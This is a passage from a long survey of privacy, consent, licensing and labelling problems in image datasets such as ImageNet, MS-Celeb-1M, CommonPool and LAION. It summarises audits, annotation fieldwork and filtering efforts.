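The pictures also change purpose as they move between datasets. The face recognition dataset MegaFace took its pictures from YFCC100M, Yahoo's collection of 100 million Flickr photographs and videos, and another face dataset, DiveFace, took pictures from MegaFace. Five other datasets in the sample used pictures from MS COCO, a dataset for recognising everyday objects, for purposes ranging from detecting shadows to classifying emotions. Someone who had agreed to appear in a picture of a kitchen might have objected to a program classifying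 their emotions. Only three of the 22 datasets that borrowed from earlier ones came with any discussion of the earlier dataset's licence.

Five of the 125 datasets had been withdrawn. Scheuerman and colleagues counted how often papers cited three of the face and person datasets around and after their withdrawal:

| Dataset | Withdrawn | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | June 2019 | 239 | 337 | 394 |
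| DukeMTMC | June 2019 | 337 | 405 | 552 |
| MegaFace | June 2020 | not given | 180 | 166 |

MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of "celebrity" faces, which included journalists and activists. DukeMTMC was video of students walking across the Duke University campus, and the filming violated the plan the university's ethics board had approved. Researchers and journalists linked both datasets to surveillance of Uighurs in China. The makers of Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020 over offensive labels and pictures, but it still drew 145 citations in 2021. Another dataset held pictures of transgender people before and after transition, taken from their YouTube videos without explicit consent. It was removed without a statement, so there was no withdrawal date from which to count later citations.

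A citation doesn't prove that anyone used the data, since a paper may cite a dataset to criticise it. But other evidence shows that people kept using these datasets. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites research which found that DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were still available on file-sharing sites and in derived datasets, and that published papers had used them hundreds of times after the withdrawals. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites a count of 21 GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M.

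Microsoft's explanation for withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M gave users little reason to stop using it. According to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), the company told the *Financial Times* that it had retired the website "because the research challenge is over". A group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned-up version as training data for a 2019 face recognition contest. Even the 2020 study, which raises concerns about the dataset, used that version to test a realistic system.

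### Résumés, passports and blurred faces

General image-text datasets also contain people, though less obviously than face datasets do. In April 2025, Hong, Hutson and colleagues searched for personal information in the smallest version of CommonPool, a random 0.1% sample containing 12.8 million image-text pairs (*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025). They used software to read text in the images and flag possible names, addresses and identity numbers, then checked flagged items by hand because many were false alarms.

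They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, some of them children's. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

The clearest count is of résumés. A keyword search of a sample containing a thousandth of the dataset found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. The team removed templates, fake people and illegible pages, which left 805. Of these, 168 shared at least three details, such as a job title or graduation year, with a public profile or news item under the same name. The team therefore estimated that the whole dataset contained between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. The true number is probably higher, because the search would have missed many résumés and some real people have no public profile.

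CommonPool's makers had tried to protect people by running a face detector over every picture and having the download program blur the faces it found. To test this, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, from Amazon, on 100,000 random pictures. It found faces in 1,445 pictures where the first detector had found none. Checked by hand, 854 of these showed real human faces, and the rest were drawings or false alarms. Scaled up to the full dataset, that gives

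$$\frac{854}{100{,}000} \times 12.8 \text{ billion} \approx 109 \text{ million}$$

pictures with faces that the blurring missed, with a confidence interval of 100 to 119 million. Most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, so many would be hard to recognise. The large total therefore overstates the danger to individuals somewhat, though the team also found sharp, clear faces, some with names beside them.

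Tracing the documents to their sources was harder than finding them. Of the 168 résumés, 54 came from a Microsoft Bing address and 53 from Pinterest's image server, neither of which shows who first posted them. The Wayback Machine had records for only 70. In one case the team traced a military document with a social security number to a social media account in the person's own name. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it.

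In the sample, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, although all had worked when the makers built the dataset two years earlier. Of the failures, 35.4% were dead links and 19.0% were refusals by the server. Hong and colleagues interpret the refusals as an explicit rejection of consent to automatic downloading. Some surely are, but website owners may also block unknown programs to save money rather than because they object to AI.

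In December 2023 a researcher reported child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, and its makers took the dataset offline. In August 2024 they released Re-LAION-5B, a new version without the links to the detected material.

### Does posting or licensing a picture amount to consent?

Some dataset makers argue that people who post pictures publicly have accepted that others will use them. One team took pictures for a face dataset from Hot or Not, a site where strangers rated people's looks, and wrote that users who submit photographs "waive their privacy expectations". The argument is weak even there, since agreeing to be rated by strangers is different from agreeing to let one's pictures be used to train software. It also assumes that people uploaded their own pictures, which Scheuerman and colleagues doubt.

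LAION has a better case. When Schuhmann and colleagues released LAION-5B, the companies with the largest image-text datasets kept them private, so outsiders could not check what was in them. LAION published its table, its code and a search tool that let people look for pictures of themselves, and it recommended academic use only. Lee's and Hong's teams could audit CommonPool because it is public too. Requiring permission for every picture might leave large datasets to companies that can pay. *Automating Ambiguity* raises the same worry about replacing scraped pictures with paid ones.

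LAION's position was less convincing when someone found their own medical records through the dataset and wanted them removed. According to Hong and colleagues, a LAION member replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, since LAION's team "are not hosting any of these images". LAION did not store the pictures, but its table directed developers to them. The search tool, now offline, helped only people who already suspected they were in the dataset.

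Other makers rely on licences. Eight of the datasets in Scheuerman's sample used only pictures under Creative Commons, standard licences that let people reuse a work on stated conditions. This respects the photographer's choice of licence, although the photographer made that choice before anyone mentioned training AI. It doesn't settle whether the person photographed agreed, since that person usually doesn't own the copyright and may never have heard of the licence.

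Licences also become less informative as datasets build on one another. CommonPool's licence covers only the table of links and captions, and it allows commercial use although the makers intended the dataset for research. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer dataset of 103.8 million pictures, of which 46.3 million came through LAION. Its makers list a licence for every source and removed pictures that came from known stock-photo companies or had likely watermarks, but they state that these filters are "not a representation of legal clearance". ImageNet's terms of access, which Hugging Face reproduces, protect the makers further by requiring users to limit themselves to non-commercial research and education and to accept responsibility for any legal claims that arise from their use.

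Many owners have tried to refuse. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 122 million English-captioned pairs in CommonPool carry some copyright information, and that 9% to 13% of its pictures have watermarks. About 60% of the pictures from the 50 largest domains came from sites whose terms forbid scraping, the automatic copying of their content. Those domains supply about 45% of the English pictures, so the pictures from sites that forbid scraping make up roughly a quarter of the English total. A copyright notice asserts ownership, while a site's terms express the wishes of the company that runs it, which may not match those of the photographer or the person in the picture.

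Site owners can also use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs to stay away. Of the images from sites whose file mentioned OpenAI's crawler, 93.1% came from sites that banned it completely. But researchers normally download CommonPool with a different program, which a ban naming OpenAI's crawler doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues report that such files can be legally binding in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research.

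Privacy laws differ on whether they protect personal information that is already public. Hong and colleagues point out that the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, does cover it. California's privacy law largely exempts information that people have made public themselves. In copyright cases against Anthropic and Meta, American judges treated training on protected works as fair use but left open the question of pirated copies. A company's use of a picture may therefore be allowed under one law and not under another.

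Posting a picture is still not the same as consenting to its use in a dataset. Hong and colleagues draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. They found a news photograph of a high school student at a queer event, with the student's name in the caption. The student had given the picture to a reporter for an article, which is hard to see as agreement to any other use. Dataset makers can reasonably argue that open research sometimes justifies using pictures without consent, but they would have to weigh the benefits against the harm to people like the student.

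### What disclosure laws add

Two recent laws require some AI developers to publish information about their training data. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. They have to name the large public datasets they used. For data they scraped themselves, they must describe their crawlers and the collection period. They must also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer.

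California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners, the collection period, and whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material.

The most useful item for an auditor is the name of a public dataset, because it leads to a table of links that anyone can examine. If a company scraped its own pictures, the cricket club's small site would probably fall outside the top 10% of domains, and even a complete list of domains would not show which pictures the company copied. Neither law requires a list of individual pictures, and neither would normally cover a narrow classifier such as the school's lunch camera, because it is not a general-purpose or generative model.

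Lee and colleagues recommend that dataset makers publish the address of the page where each picture appeared. Adding this column to the table would let an auditor find the club's notice and the photographer's name, or an archived copy of them. It would also help a stranger identify the batsman.

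## Who decides the labels for people, and what ImageNet's repair changed

In most labelled datasets of people, an annotator who doesn't know the person in a photograph picks a label for them from a list that somebody else wrote. Both the list and the annotator's choice can reflect a position on a contested question, such as how many races there are or when a person starts to look old. An auditor who finds such a position needs to know which of the two it came from, because hiring better annotators won't fix a bad list.

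### Labelling as paid work

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied this at two companies that label pictures for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They observed the work for several weeks in 2019 and drew on 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers, some of them at other firms. Both companies practise "impact sourcing", which means hiring from poor or vulnerable groups. The Argentine company employed about 200 people, mainly from very poor neighbourhoods, at the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The Bulgarian company used about 60 refugees and migrants from the Middle East as freelancers and paid them by the picture.

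In one project in Sofia, a client wanted labelled faces for a face recognition program on mobile phones. Its short emailed instructions required annotators to draw a box around each face and mark the person as male or female; as a baby, child, adult or old person (65 and over); and as one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". The list separates three East Asian nationalities but has no category for people from the Middle East, where almost all the annotation company's workers came from.

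Nobody on the team questioned the list. Ali, the annotator who managed the project, told the researchers that the work was easy. When the interviewer asked how he could tell that a woman was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around her eyes, where the interviewer could hardly see any wrinkles. The company's founder said that when in doubt, they would ask the client, and that "we usually obey everything that they say".

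Annotators in Buenos Aires also passed their doubts up the hierarchy, first to a reviewer, then to the team leader, a quality analyst and finally the client. One reviewer had been certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along. In another project, a prospective client let the team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station. The team found this uncomfortable and tried to guess what the client would want. Managers at both companies defined quality roughly as doing what the client expects.

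This affects how to interpret agreement between annotators. Luccioni and Rolnick's wildlife specialists worked separately, so their agreement was evidence about the animals. In Sofia, managers held "alignment meetings" when annotators' labels differed. High agreement after such a meeting mostly shows that the annotators have learned the client's rule.

Miceli and colleagues conclude that the client's power shapes datasets more than the annotators' prejudices do. Miceli and Schuessler repeat this in a plain-language summary, the Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision* (2021), writing that power differentials shape datasets "much more than annotators' subjectivities". The fieldwork supports the claim for companies like these two, but the researchers chose them partly for their clear hierarchies and passed over crowdsourcing sites like the one ImageNet's makers used. Several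 annotators in Sofia also spoke limited English, so "it's easy" may have been the simplest thing to say. An annotator who finds the client's categories obvious may be deferring to the client or may just share the client's view. Asking annotators to label the same photographs in their own words, without a list, would help distinguish deference from agreement.

More recent work puts more weight on the workers. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, argue that data workers are far from impartial and bring biases into the data that go beyond right and wrong answers. The two findings are compatible, because in the Sofia project the client decided that old age starts at 65, and Ali decided who looked 65. People on the client's side also have their own backgrounds, and Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024), in *Products of Positionality*, study how these tech workers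 shape identity concepts in computer vision.

### Race and gender in face databases

Academic datasets have the same problem, and their makers rarely explain how they dealt with it. For *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020), Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues collected 277 research papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019 and examined the documentation of 92 image databases that these papers mention. In 33 of the databases, every picture has a label for gender, race or both.

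| | Databases with the label on every picture | Makers describe how they labelled | Makers also give a source for the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 33 | 4 | 2 |
| Race | 15 | 6 | 3 |

Dataset makers almost always used two values for gender, but they followed no common scheme for race. The Radboud Faces Database has two categories, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", while PubFig, a set of photographs of public figures, has "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian". PubFig's gender labels were "male" and "attractive woman", with no label for women in general or for attractive men, a choice that is hard to read as neutral.

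The makers of MORPH, a database of photographs from public records, described how they handled difficult cases. They found 33 people whose recorded race differed from one picture to another. For some, they used whichever race appeared on at least half of the person's pictures. For others, they looked at the pictures and chose a race if the team broadly agreed, and they put the remaining people under "Other". Scheuerman and colleagues point out that this relies on the makers' own ideas of what a race looks like, although most makers presumably relied on such ideas and didn't write them down. The 33 people's ancestry did not change between photographs, so the records must contain either clerical errors or different officials' impressions.

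Even the same racial categories can be applied differently across datasets. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested four datasets that researchers use to measure fairness. All four divide people into Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, sometimes under slightly different names. Khan and Fu trained a classifier on each dataset, expecting it to learn whatever rules the annotators had followed, and then showed all the classifiers the same faces. The classifiers agreed strongly about some people and disagreed about others, and their labels were much less consistent for some races than for others. Among people whom annotators had labelled White, the classifiers were most likely to agree if the person was blond.

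Khan and Fu conclude that each dataset encodes its own system of racial categories, and that these categories rely on stereotypes. They give the example of people from Northeast India, some of whom have features more common in East Asia. They are South Asian by geography, but an annotator who judges by appearance may well label them differently. Khan and Fu also found that the classifiers left some ethnic groups out of the category that matches their geography.

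Part of the disagreement may come from differences in photographic style. A classifier trained on one dataset also learns that dataset's lighting, poses and cameras, and may misclassify faces from another dataset as a result. Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each, which shows how consistent a dataset is with itself but doesn't remove differences in style between datasets. The finding about blond people is harder to explain by style.

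Either way, the inconsistency complicates audits of accuracy gaps. If "South Asian" covers different people in two datasets, a developer can close the gap on one and leave it open on the other. Perfect agreement between datasets wouldn't necessarily be better. Khan and Fu note that it could mean every dataset contains the same stereotype.

### Rating ImageNet's words for people

ImageNet's repair is the best-documented attempt to fix a list of labels for people. Yang and colleagues began it in autumn 2018, about a year before Crawford and Paglen's essay made the person categories notorious. They filtered the 2,832 categories twice, first for words that might offend and then for words that a picture can't show.

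For the first filter, twelve graduate students from four countries read each category's name and dictionary definition and rated it 2 if it was safe, 1 if it was "sensitive" and 0 if it was offensive in itself, like a slur. Sensitive words could offend if someone applied them wrongly. They included words for nationality, religion, politics, gender or sexual orientation, and words with bad connotations, like "thief". The instructions suggested that students ask themselves whether they would dislike being called the word. Students who were unsure had to choose one of the lower marks. The spreadsheet started with a 0 beside every word, so a category stayed out unless a student cleared it.

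The students rejected 1,593 categories, which held 600,040 pictures. The rejected categories included "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist". The objection is to guessing that a stranger is one of these, even though there is nothing wrong with being one.

This was a sensible way to avoid missing slurs, but the results were not very consistent. The instructions list "Woman" as an example of a sensitive label, yet "daughter" and "sister" were classified as safe. Yang and colleagues do not report how much the students agreed with one another, and twelve students at one American university may not notice everything that would offend people elsewhere. The team acknowledged that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and said it would let visitors to the ImageNet website report more words.

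The students judged the words without looking at the pictures in each category. Their instructions were to ignore whether a picture could show what the word described.

### What imageability measures

The second filter addressed that question. Yang and colleagues used a measure from the psychology of language called imageability, or how readily a word calls up a mental image. Mechanical Turk workers saw the 1,239 remaining categories with their definitions and rated how easy each one was to picture, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy).

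The team mixed in twenty test words with known answers, such as "skier" (5) and "agnostic" (1), and threw out all the ratings of any worker whose typical error on these was 2 points or more. To decide when a category had enough ratings, they compared the three newest ratings with all the earlier ones. If the earlier ratings had mean μ and standard deviation σ, they stopped once each new rating *x* satisfied

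$$\mu - \sigma \le x \le \mu + \sigma$$

The rule for when to stop collecting ratings was meant to gather more of them for ambiguous words, but it can stop early even when workers disagree strongly. On average, a category received 8.8 ratings. If the first two workers give a category 4 and 5, the mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so three more ratings of 4 or 5 are enough. If they give 1 and 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation 2, so any three further ratings satisfy the rule and collection stops after five.

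Each category's final score was the average of its ratings, and the median score was 2.60. After looking through the results, the team set the cut-off at 4.

| Category | Imageability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 1.20 | Out |
| Cotter (a Scottish peasant) | 1.70 | Out |
| Job candidate | 2.64 | Out |
| Peasant | 3.36 | Out |
| Bookworm | 3.77 | Out |
| Cashier | 4.20 | In |
| Mother | 4.3 | In |
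| Skier | 4.50 | In |
| Sister | 4.6 | In |
| Rock star | 4.86 | In |
| Daughter | 5.0 | In |

This removed another 1,081 categories and left 158, with 133,697 pictures.

The bottom row of the table shows a problem with the measure. People can easily picture a daughter, but a photograph of a stranger shows at most that she is female. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that computer vision needs a measure of how easily a picture can show something, and wrote that they used imageability instead because psychologists had already worked out how to measure it. The scores also depend on vocabulary. "Cotter" scored much lower than "peasant", probably because few workers knew the word.

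A more direct method would have been to show people photographs without captions and ask whether they could tell, for example, that the person shown was somebody's daughter. This would have cost more, but it was probably feasible with only 1,239 categories.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether a classifier finds imageable categories easier. They trained one on 143 of the safe categories, with 700 training pictures each. It got 63.8% of test pictures right in the imageable categories and 53.0% in the others. The correlation between a category's score and the classifier's accuracy was only 0.23, so imageability accounts for about 5% of the variation. The exceptions are instructive:

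- "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored 2.5 for imageability, but the classifier was right 89% of the time. Search engines had returned pictures of ancient artefacts, which look nothing like the pictures in the other categories.
- "Bridegroom" scored a perfect 5.0, but the classifier managed only 40%, mainly because WordNet has a second "bridegroom" category with a slightly different definition.

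High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a category of person is visible. The classifier for "ancient" had learned to recognise old objects.

### Counting people without labelling them

To find out who appeared in the surviving categories, Yang and colleagues took 100 pictures from each of the 139 that had enough and asked Mechanical Turk workers to mark the gender, skin colour and age of everyone who seemed to belong to the category. For gender, workers could choose "male", "female" or "unsure", and the team stressed that this recorded how a person looked to others, which might not match the person's identity. Women were under-represented overall, and on average workers marked dark skin in only 6.2% of a category's pictures.

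The team decided not to publish these gender, skin colour and age labels because a wrong guess could distress the person pictured, although other researchers would have found the labels useful. Instead it proposed a web tool that would return a balanced selection of pictures, such as equal numbers of male and female programmers, by leaving out some pictures from the larger group.

Leaving pictures out can also reveal the labels. If a category consists mostly of women, a user who asks for balance and sees that a picture has disappeared can infer that the person in it was labelled female. To prevent this, the tool would always drop a tenth of the smaller group's pictures as well. Yang and colleagues concede that, because the labels are secret, nobody outside the team could use them to measure how a model's mistakes differ between groups. They evidently thought guesses from appearance were good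 enough for statistics about a thousand people, but should not be attached to one person's photograph.

### Blurring faces

Neither filter changed the 1,000-category contest version, because its three categories of people passed both. But its images also show passers-by, musicians and people holding beer bottles, and few of these people can have known they were in the dataset.

In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Yang, Yau and colleagues set out to hide the faces of people in the dataset. They ran Amazon's face detector over all 1,431,093 pictures and had Mechanical Turk workers correct the boxes it drew. In 50 pictures of Bernese mountain dogs, for example, the detector marked 20 human faces that weren't there, and the workers reduced this to three. The workers also added faces the detector had missed, which matters for fairness because any group it missed more often would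 otherwise have less privacy. The final count was 562,626 faces. Faces appeared in 97.5% of the pictures of bridegrooms, 59% of the pictures of clothing and under 2% of the pictures of birds.

The team then trained several types of neural network on three versions of the dataset: the original, one with blurred faces and one with a grey box over each face. They tested each network on pictures treated the same way as those it was trained on. An answer counted as correct if it was among the network's five best guesses. By that measure, accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points with blurring and 0.7 with grey boxes. They also adapted the networks to four other tasks, including classifying features of faces. Networks first trained on blurred pictures did about as well as the rest.

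So protecting people in a dataset does not ruin it, at least for object recognition, contrary to the usual objection. But Yang and colleagues stress that blurring comes with no formal guarantee, because people and programs can sometimes recognise a person by height or clothing. Blurring also leaves labels unchanged, so a man labelled as a bridegroom keeps that label without having agreed to it.

### What remained after the repair

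ImageNet's makers released the filtered version of the full dataset in early 2021. It has 2,674 fewer categories than the 2011 version, the same number the two filters had rejected. Luccioni and Crawford examined what was left.

They found that 25,593 pictures from the removed categories were still in ImageNet under other labels. Many pictures had more than one label, and removing a category only removed the copies filed under it. The remaining pictures equal only about 2.5% of the roughly one million that the repair removed, and some of the label changes are harmless, such as from "songstress" to "singer". Others look worse than before. Some pictures once filed under "cover girl" now appear only as "G-string", and some from "lover" appear as "bosom".

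Some of the 158 surviving categories contain pictures that few people would call safe. "Birth" includes graphic photographs of women giving birth, "sleeper" includes people photographed without their knowledge while asleep on trains, and "model" consists largely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. Luccioni and Crawford's complaint that Yang and colleagues never defined safety isn't quite fair, because the instructions given to the students define what makes a word unsafe. But that definition doesn't cover pictures, and the repair included no check of whether the pictures were fit to use.

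The list of remaining labels also has faults that the filters should have caught. It includes "friend", "stranger" and "acquaintance", which describe a relation between two people and can't be true of one person alone. It also includes "professor" and "assistant professor", although the instructions to the workers gave "professor" as an example of a word that is only moderately easy to picture. The images for "president" show only American presidents.

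Luccioni and Crawford's claim that the "rapper" category shows only Black men may be too strong. In Yang and colleagues' sample, workers marked dark skin in 66.4% of the category's pictures. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because skin colour is not the same as race and the workers could also choose "medium", but the difference is a reason to count again.

### Who uses the repaired version

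Hardly anyone had adopted the repaired version of ImageNet by 2023. Luccioni and Crawford surveyed 65 models, 20 of which appeared after the repaired version was released. Of those 20, only MViTv2 was trained on it, and the other 19 still used the old categories.

The old version is no longer on ImageNet's website, but file-sharing sites still offer it, and large companies have their own copies. Of the models, 32 were trained on a copy kept at Google and six on one at Microsoft. As with the withdrawn face datasets, a correction by the original makers doesn't change the copies that others already hold. Developers also have a reason to keep using the old version, because a new model is easier to compare with earlier ones if it was trained on the same pictures.

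No published survey seems to cover the models of 2025 and 2026, so the current share is unknown. Developers can still build on the older models, but many now start from image-text datasets, so ImageNet's list matters less than it did. The number of categories a model was first trained on is a good clue to which version of ImageNet it used. The 2011 version has 21,841 categories, Google's copy has 21,843, and the repaired version has 19,167.

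### Is it a mistake to label identity from appearance?

Luccioni and Crawford argue that labelling people in images is itself wrong, above all when those people never agreed to it, and that neither removing the rudest words nor using a better filter would solve the problem. They argue that the practice rests on what they call automated essentialism, the assumption that people have fixed and visible attributes from which somebody else can define who they are. They ask why a person hanging up laundry should be labelled a "washerwoman", or a woman holding a child a "mother".

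This is clearly true of labels like "stranger" and "daughter", because the information isn't in the picture. Evidence from face databases shows that it is also true of race, at least in part. If race were simply visible, MORPH's makers wouldn't have had to vote on it, and four datasets that use the same four racial categories would agree more than they do.

Gender labels are often wrong for transgender people. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity + Algorithms* summarises a 2018 study in which Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people about software that infers gender from appearance. Most had very negative views of it. They doubted that software could recognise something as subjective as gender, and worried about privacy and the harm of being misgendered by a machine. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but whether they are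 right to doubt that gender is visible doesn't depend on how many people agree.

The argument is less convincing for labels based on what people are doing. A photograph can show that somebody is skiing. The label "skier" goes a little further by making skiing part of who the person is, but a dataset could use "person skiing" instead. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility for "basketball player". ImageNet's makers had left verbs out of the dataset, so they could record an activity only as a kind of person. Much of what Luccioni and Crawford object to in "washerwoman" would disappear if the label described the washing.

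Occupations fall somewhere in between. A person in a nurse's uniform may be a model posing for a stock photograph, so the label "nurse" is a guess, though often a useful one. A blind person whose phone describes the street would probably want to hear that a police officer is approaching, and sighted people rely on the uniform too. The label "person in police uniform" would be nearly as useful and would describe only what is visible in the image.

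Recording perceived race and gender can also be justified, because people act on their perceptions of others. Khan and Fu cite Hanna and others' argument that researchers can't ignore racial categories, since people's lives are affected by the race others believe them to be. For example, an employer may turn away applicants who look foreign without knowing their ancestry. A label that records how viewers saw someone describes the viewers' perception, so it can be true whatever the person's identity. Yang and colleagues used their gender labels in this way. The label becomes misleading when it is no longer marked as a perception, as in UTKFace's gender column, and a classifier presents a stranger's impression as a fact about the person.

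Luccioni and Crawford prefer letting people label themselves. They point to Casual Conversations, a dataset of people who agreed to take part, were paid, and gave their own age and gender. This settles the question of consent and gives the decision to the people who should make it. But it is expensive and can't be done for pictures scraped from the web.

Self-given labels can't make identity visible. A developer who trains a gender classifier on them is still guessing each new person's gender from their face, without that person having stated it. Developers whose product needs a user's gender can usually ask the user. Self-given labels are better suited to testing, because an auditor can use them to check whether a face detector misses more women than men without having to guess who is a woman.

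## Counting what images and captions contain, and what passes to models

Auditors of large datasets use models to count what the images contain, such as face detectors, gender classifiers and pornography filters. No team of annotators could look through 400 million web pictures, and nobody can ask the people in them how they would label themselves. Using models lets auditors cover a whole dataset instead of a few chosen pictures, but the counts also reflect the models' mistakes and assumptions.

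### A census of ImageNet

In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) carried out what they call a census of ImageNet's contest version. They used a set of face models called InsightFace, which detected 101,070 people in 83,436 of the training and validation images. It classified 73,746 of them as men, with an average age of 33, and 26,840 as women, with an average age of 26. They compared these results with an earlier count that used another model, DEX. Across the 1,000 categories, the two models' counts of people were closely correlated (0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Their results for gender (0.72) and age (0.57) were less closely correlated.

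InsightFace and DEX agreed closely, but both had missed most of the faces, so comparing their results could not reveal the undercount. Yang and colleagues later had people correct a face detector's output and counted 562,626 faces. Their total includes faces from 100,000 test pictures that the census left out, but those pictures explain little of the large gap between the two counts.

Prabhu and Birhane also used the gender estimates to see who appears beside particular objects. Of the 17 categories of musical instrument, harps, cellos, oboes, flutes and violins were most skewed towards women, and drums, banjos, trombones, trumpets and saxophones towards men. This pattern matches Western stereotypes, and it may match who actually plays these instruments. People disagree about whether a dataset should reproduce such proportions or even them out, so building a dataset either way means taking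 a position.

The census also guided a search for pictures that violated someone's privacy. The pair scored every picture with a nudity filter and averaged the scores by category. Five categories stood out: bikini, miniskirt, brassiere and two overlapping categories of swimsuit. Five volunteers looked through about 7,000 pictures and all agreed on a list of 61. These were pornographic, showed exposed private parts, or had been taken up a woman's skirt or by a voyeur on a beach.

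It was sensible to have the filter narrow 1.3 million pictures to 7,000 and leave the final judgement to people. But 61 is a minimum, because one pornographic picture among a thousand barely changes a category's average score, and the volunteers would never have seen it. Context also mattered, since a picture of exposed genitals in the "kimono" category was a work by the art photographer Nobuyoshi Araki.

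The pair easily identified women in the pictures with face search engines, including teachers and medical professionals. They alerted the makers but published no details, to avoid drawing more attention to the women.

### Tiny Images

Prabhu and Birhane's most effective finding could be made without a model, by reading a dataset's labels and counting its files. The dataset, Tiny Images, held 79 million small pictures, and its makers, like ImageNet's, had taken their categories from WordNet. Its nearly 76,000 labels included racist and sexist slurs, each with its own pictures. Prabhu and Birhane write that nobody had audited the dataset before. Its makers withdrew it after news outlets covered a draft of the paper, and in her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane credits the audit with the withdrawal.

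The same words had spread to other datasets through WordNet. Tencent ML-Images, a dataset of 18 million pictures, still contained at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's makers had rejected as unsafe, including "bad person" and "orphan".

### Searching ImageNet for offensive pictures

Checking a dataset's labels won't reveal a harmful image that has a harmless label. The RedCaps team checked 50,000 of the dataset's 12 million images by hand and found one with nudity. At that rate, the full dataset would contain about 240 such images, and the rest would still be unidentified.

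*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) uses CLIP to search for such pictures. The method, Q16, is named after the question in the standard datasheet that asks whether the data might offend, insult, threaten or upset a viewer. The researchers started with 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from immoral to moral. They used the 962 with low ratings as bad examples and the 712 with high ratings as good ones, and left out the 1,267 in between. They then wrote one phrase for each side, along the lines of "This image is about something negative", and turned both phrases into CLIP vectors. Training adjusted these two vectors so that the bad pictures lay closer to one and the good pictures closer to the other, while CLIP itself stayed unchanged. A new picture gets the label of the nearer vector.

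Q16 correctly classified 96.3% of the rated pictures held back from training. It flagged 40,501 of the 1,331,167 pictures in ImageNet's contest version, or 3.0%. The categories with the most flagged pictures were gas mask (797), guillotine (783) and revolver (725), and more than half of the pictures in those categories were flagged. Q16 also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders. These things have unpleasant associations, but a plain photograph of a gas mask would offend very few people.

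The 40,501 pictures are therefore candidates, and we can infer little from the 96.3% accuracy about how many of them are offensive. The accuracy test left out pictures that raters felt lukewarm about or disagreed on. Also, with an error rate of 3.7%, Q16 would misclassify about 49,000 pictures in a dataset of this size, which is more than it flagged. The real error rate was probably different, because Schramowski and colleagues used only the worst-rated pictures as bad examples for the ImageNet search. But when almost all pictures are harmless, even a good filter can flag more harmless pictures than offensive ones.

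The most useful results came from categories with only a few flagged pictures. Q16 found swastikas under "mailbag", people in Ku Klux Klan robes under "drum" and a person murdered with a screwdriver under "screwdriver". It also found exposed genitals under "bookshop", a category that Prabhu and Birhane's volunteers had no reason to open. Schramowski and colleagues recommend that people examine the flagged pictures and describe them in the documentation rather than delete them automatically.

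Q16 itself encodes values. It flagged pictures of people hunting elephants and impala, although people disagree about whether hunting is wrong. ImageNet mostly shows certain fish and antelopes as game, while Q16 classifies hunting as morally bad, so the dataset and the auditing tool encode opposing views of hunting. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may mainly reflect the morals of the people who rated the pictures.

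### Searching LAION's captions

The makers of LAION-400M released it in 2021 with a search page. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, searched for ordinary words such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "mummy", and got pictures from pornographic websites. But the page used CLIP to choose its results, so the fault could have been in the ranking, and a few hundred such pictures among 400 million would be enough to fill the first page.

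To check the dataset itself, they searched its captions for three words and counted how many matches also had a sexual term in the caption or web address. They compared these counts with LAION's own label for each picture, which came from CLIP and gave the chance of sexual content as "unlikely", "unsure" or "NSFW" (not safe for work).

| Word in caption | Entries | With a sexual term | Of these, labelled "unlikely" |
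|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 9,327 (79%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 1,623 (59%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 4,013 (38%) |

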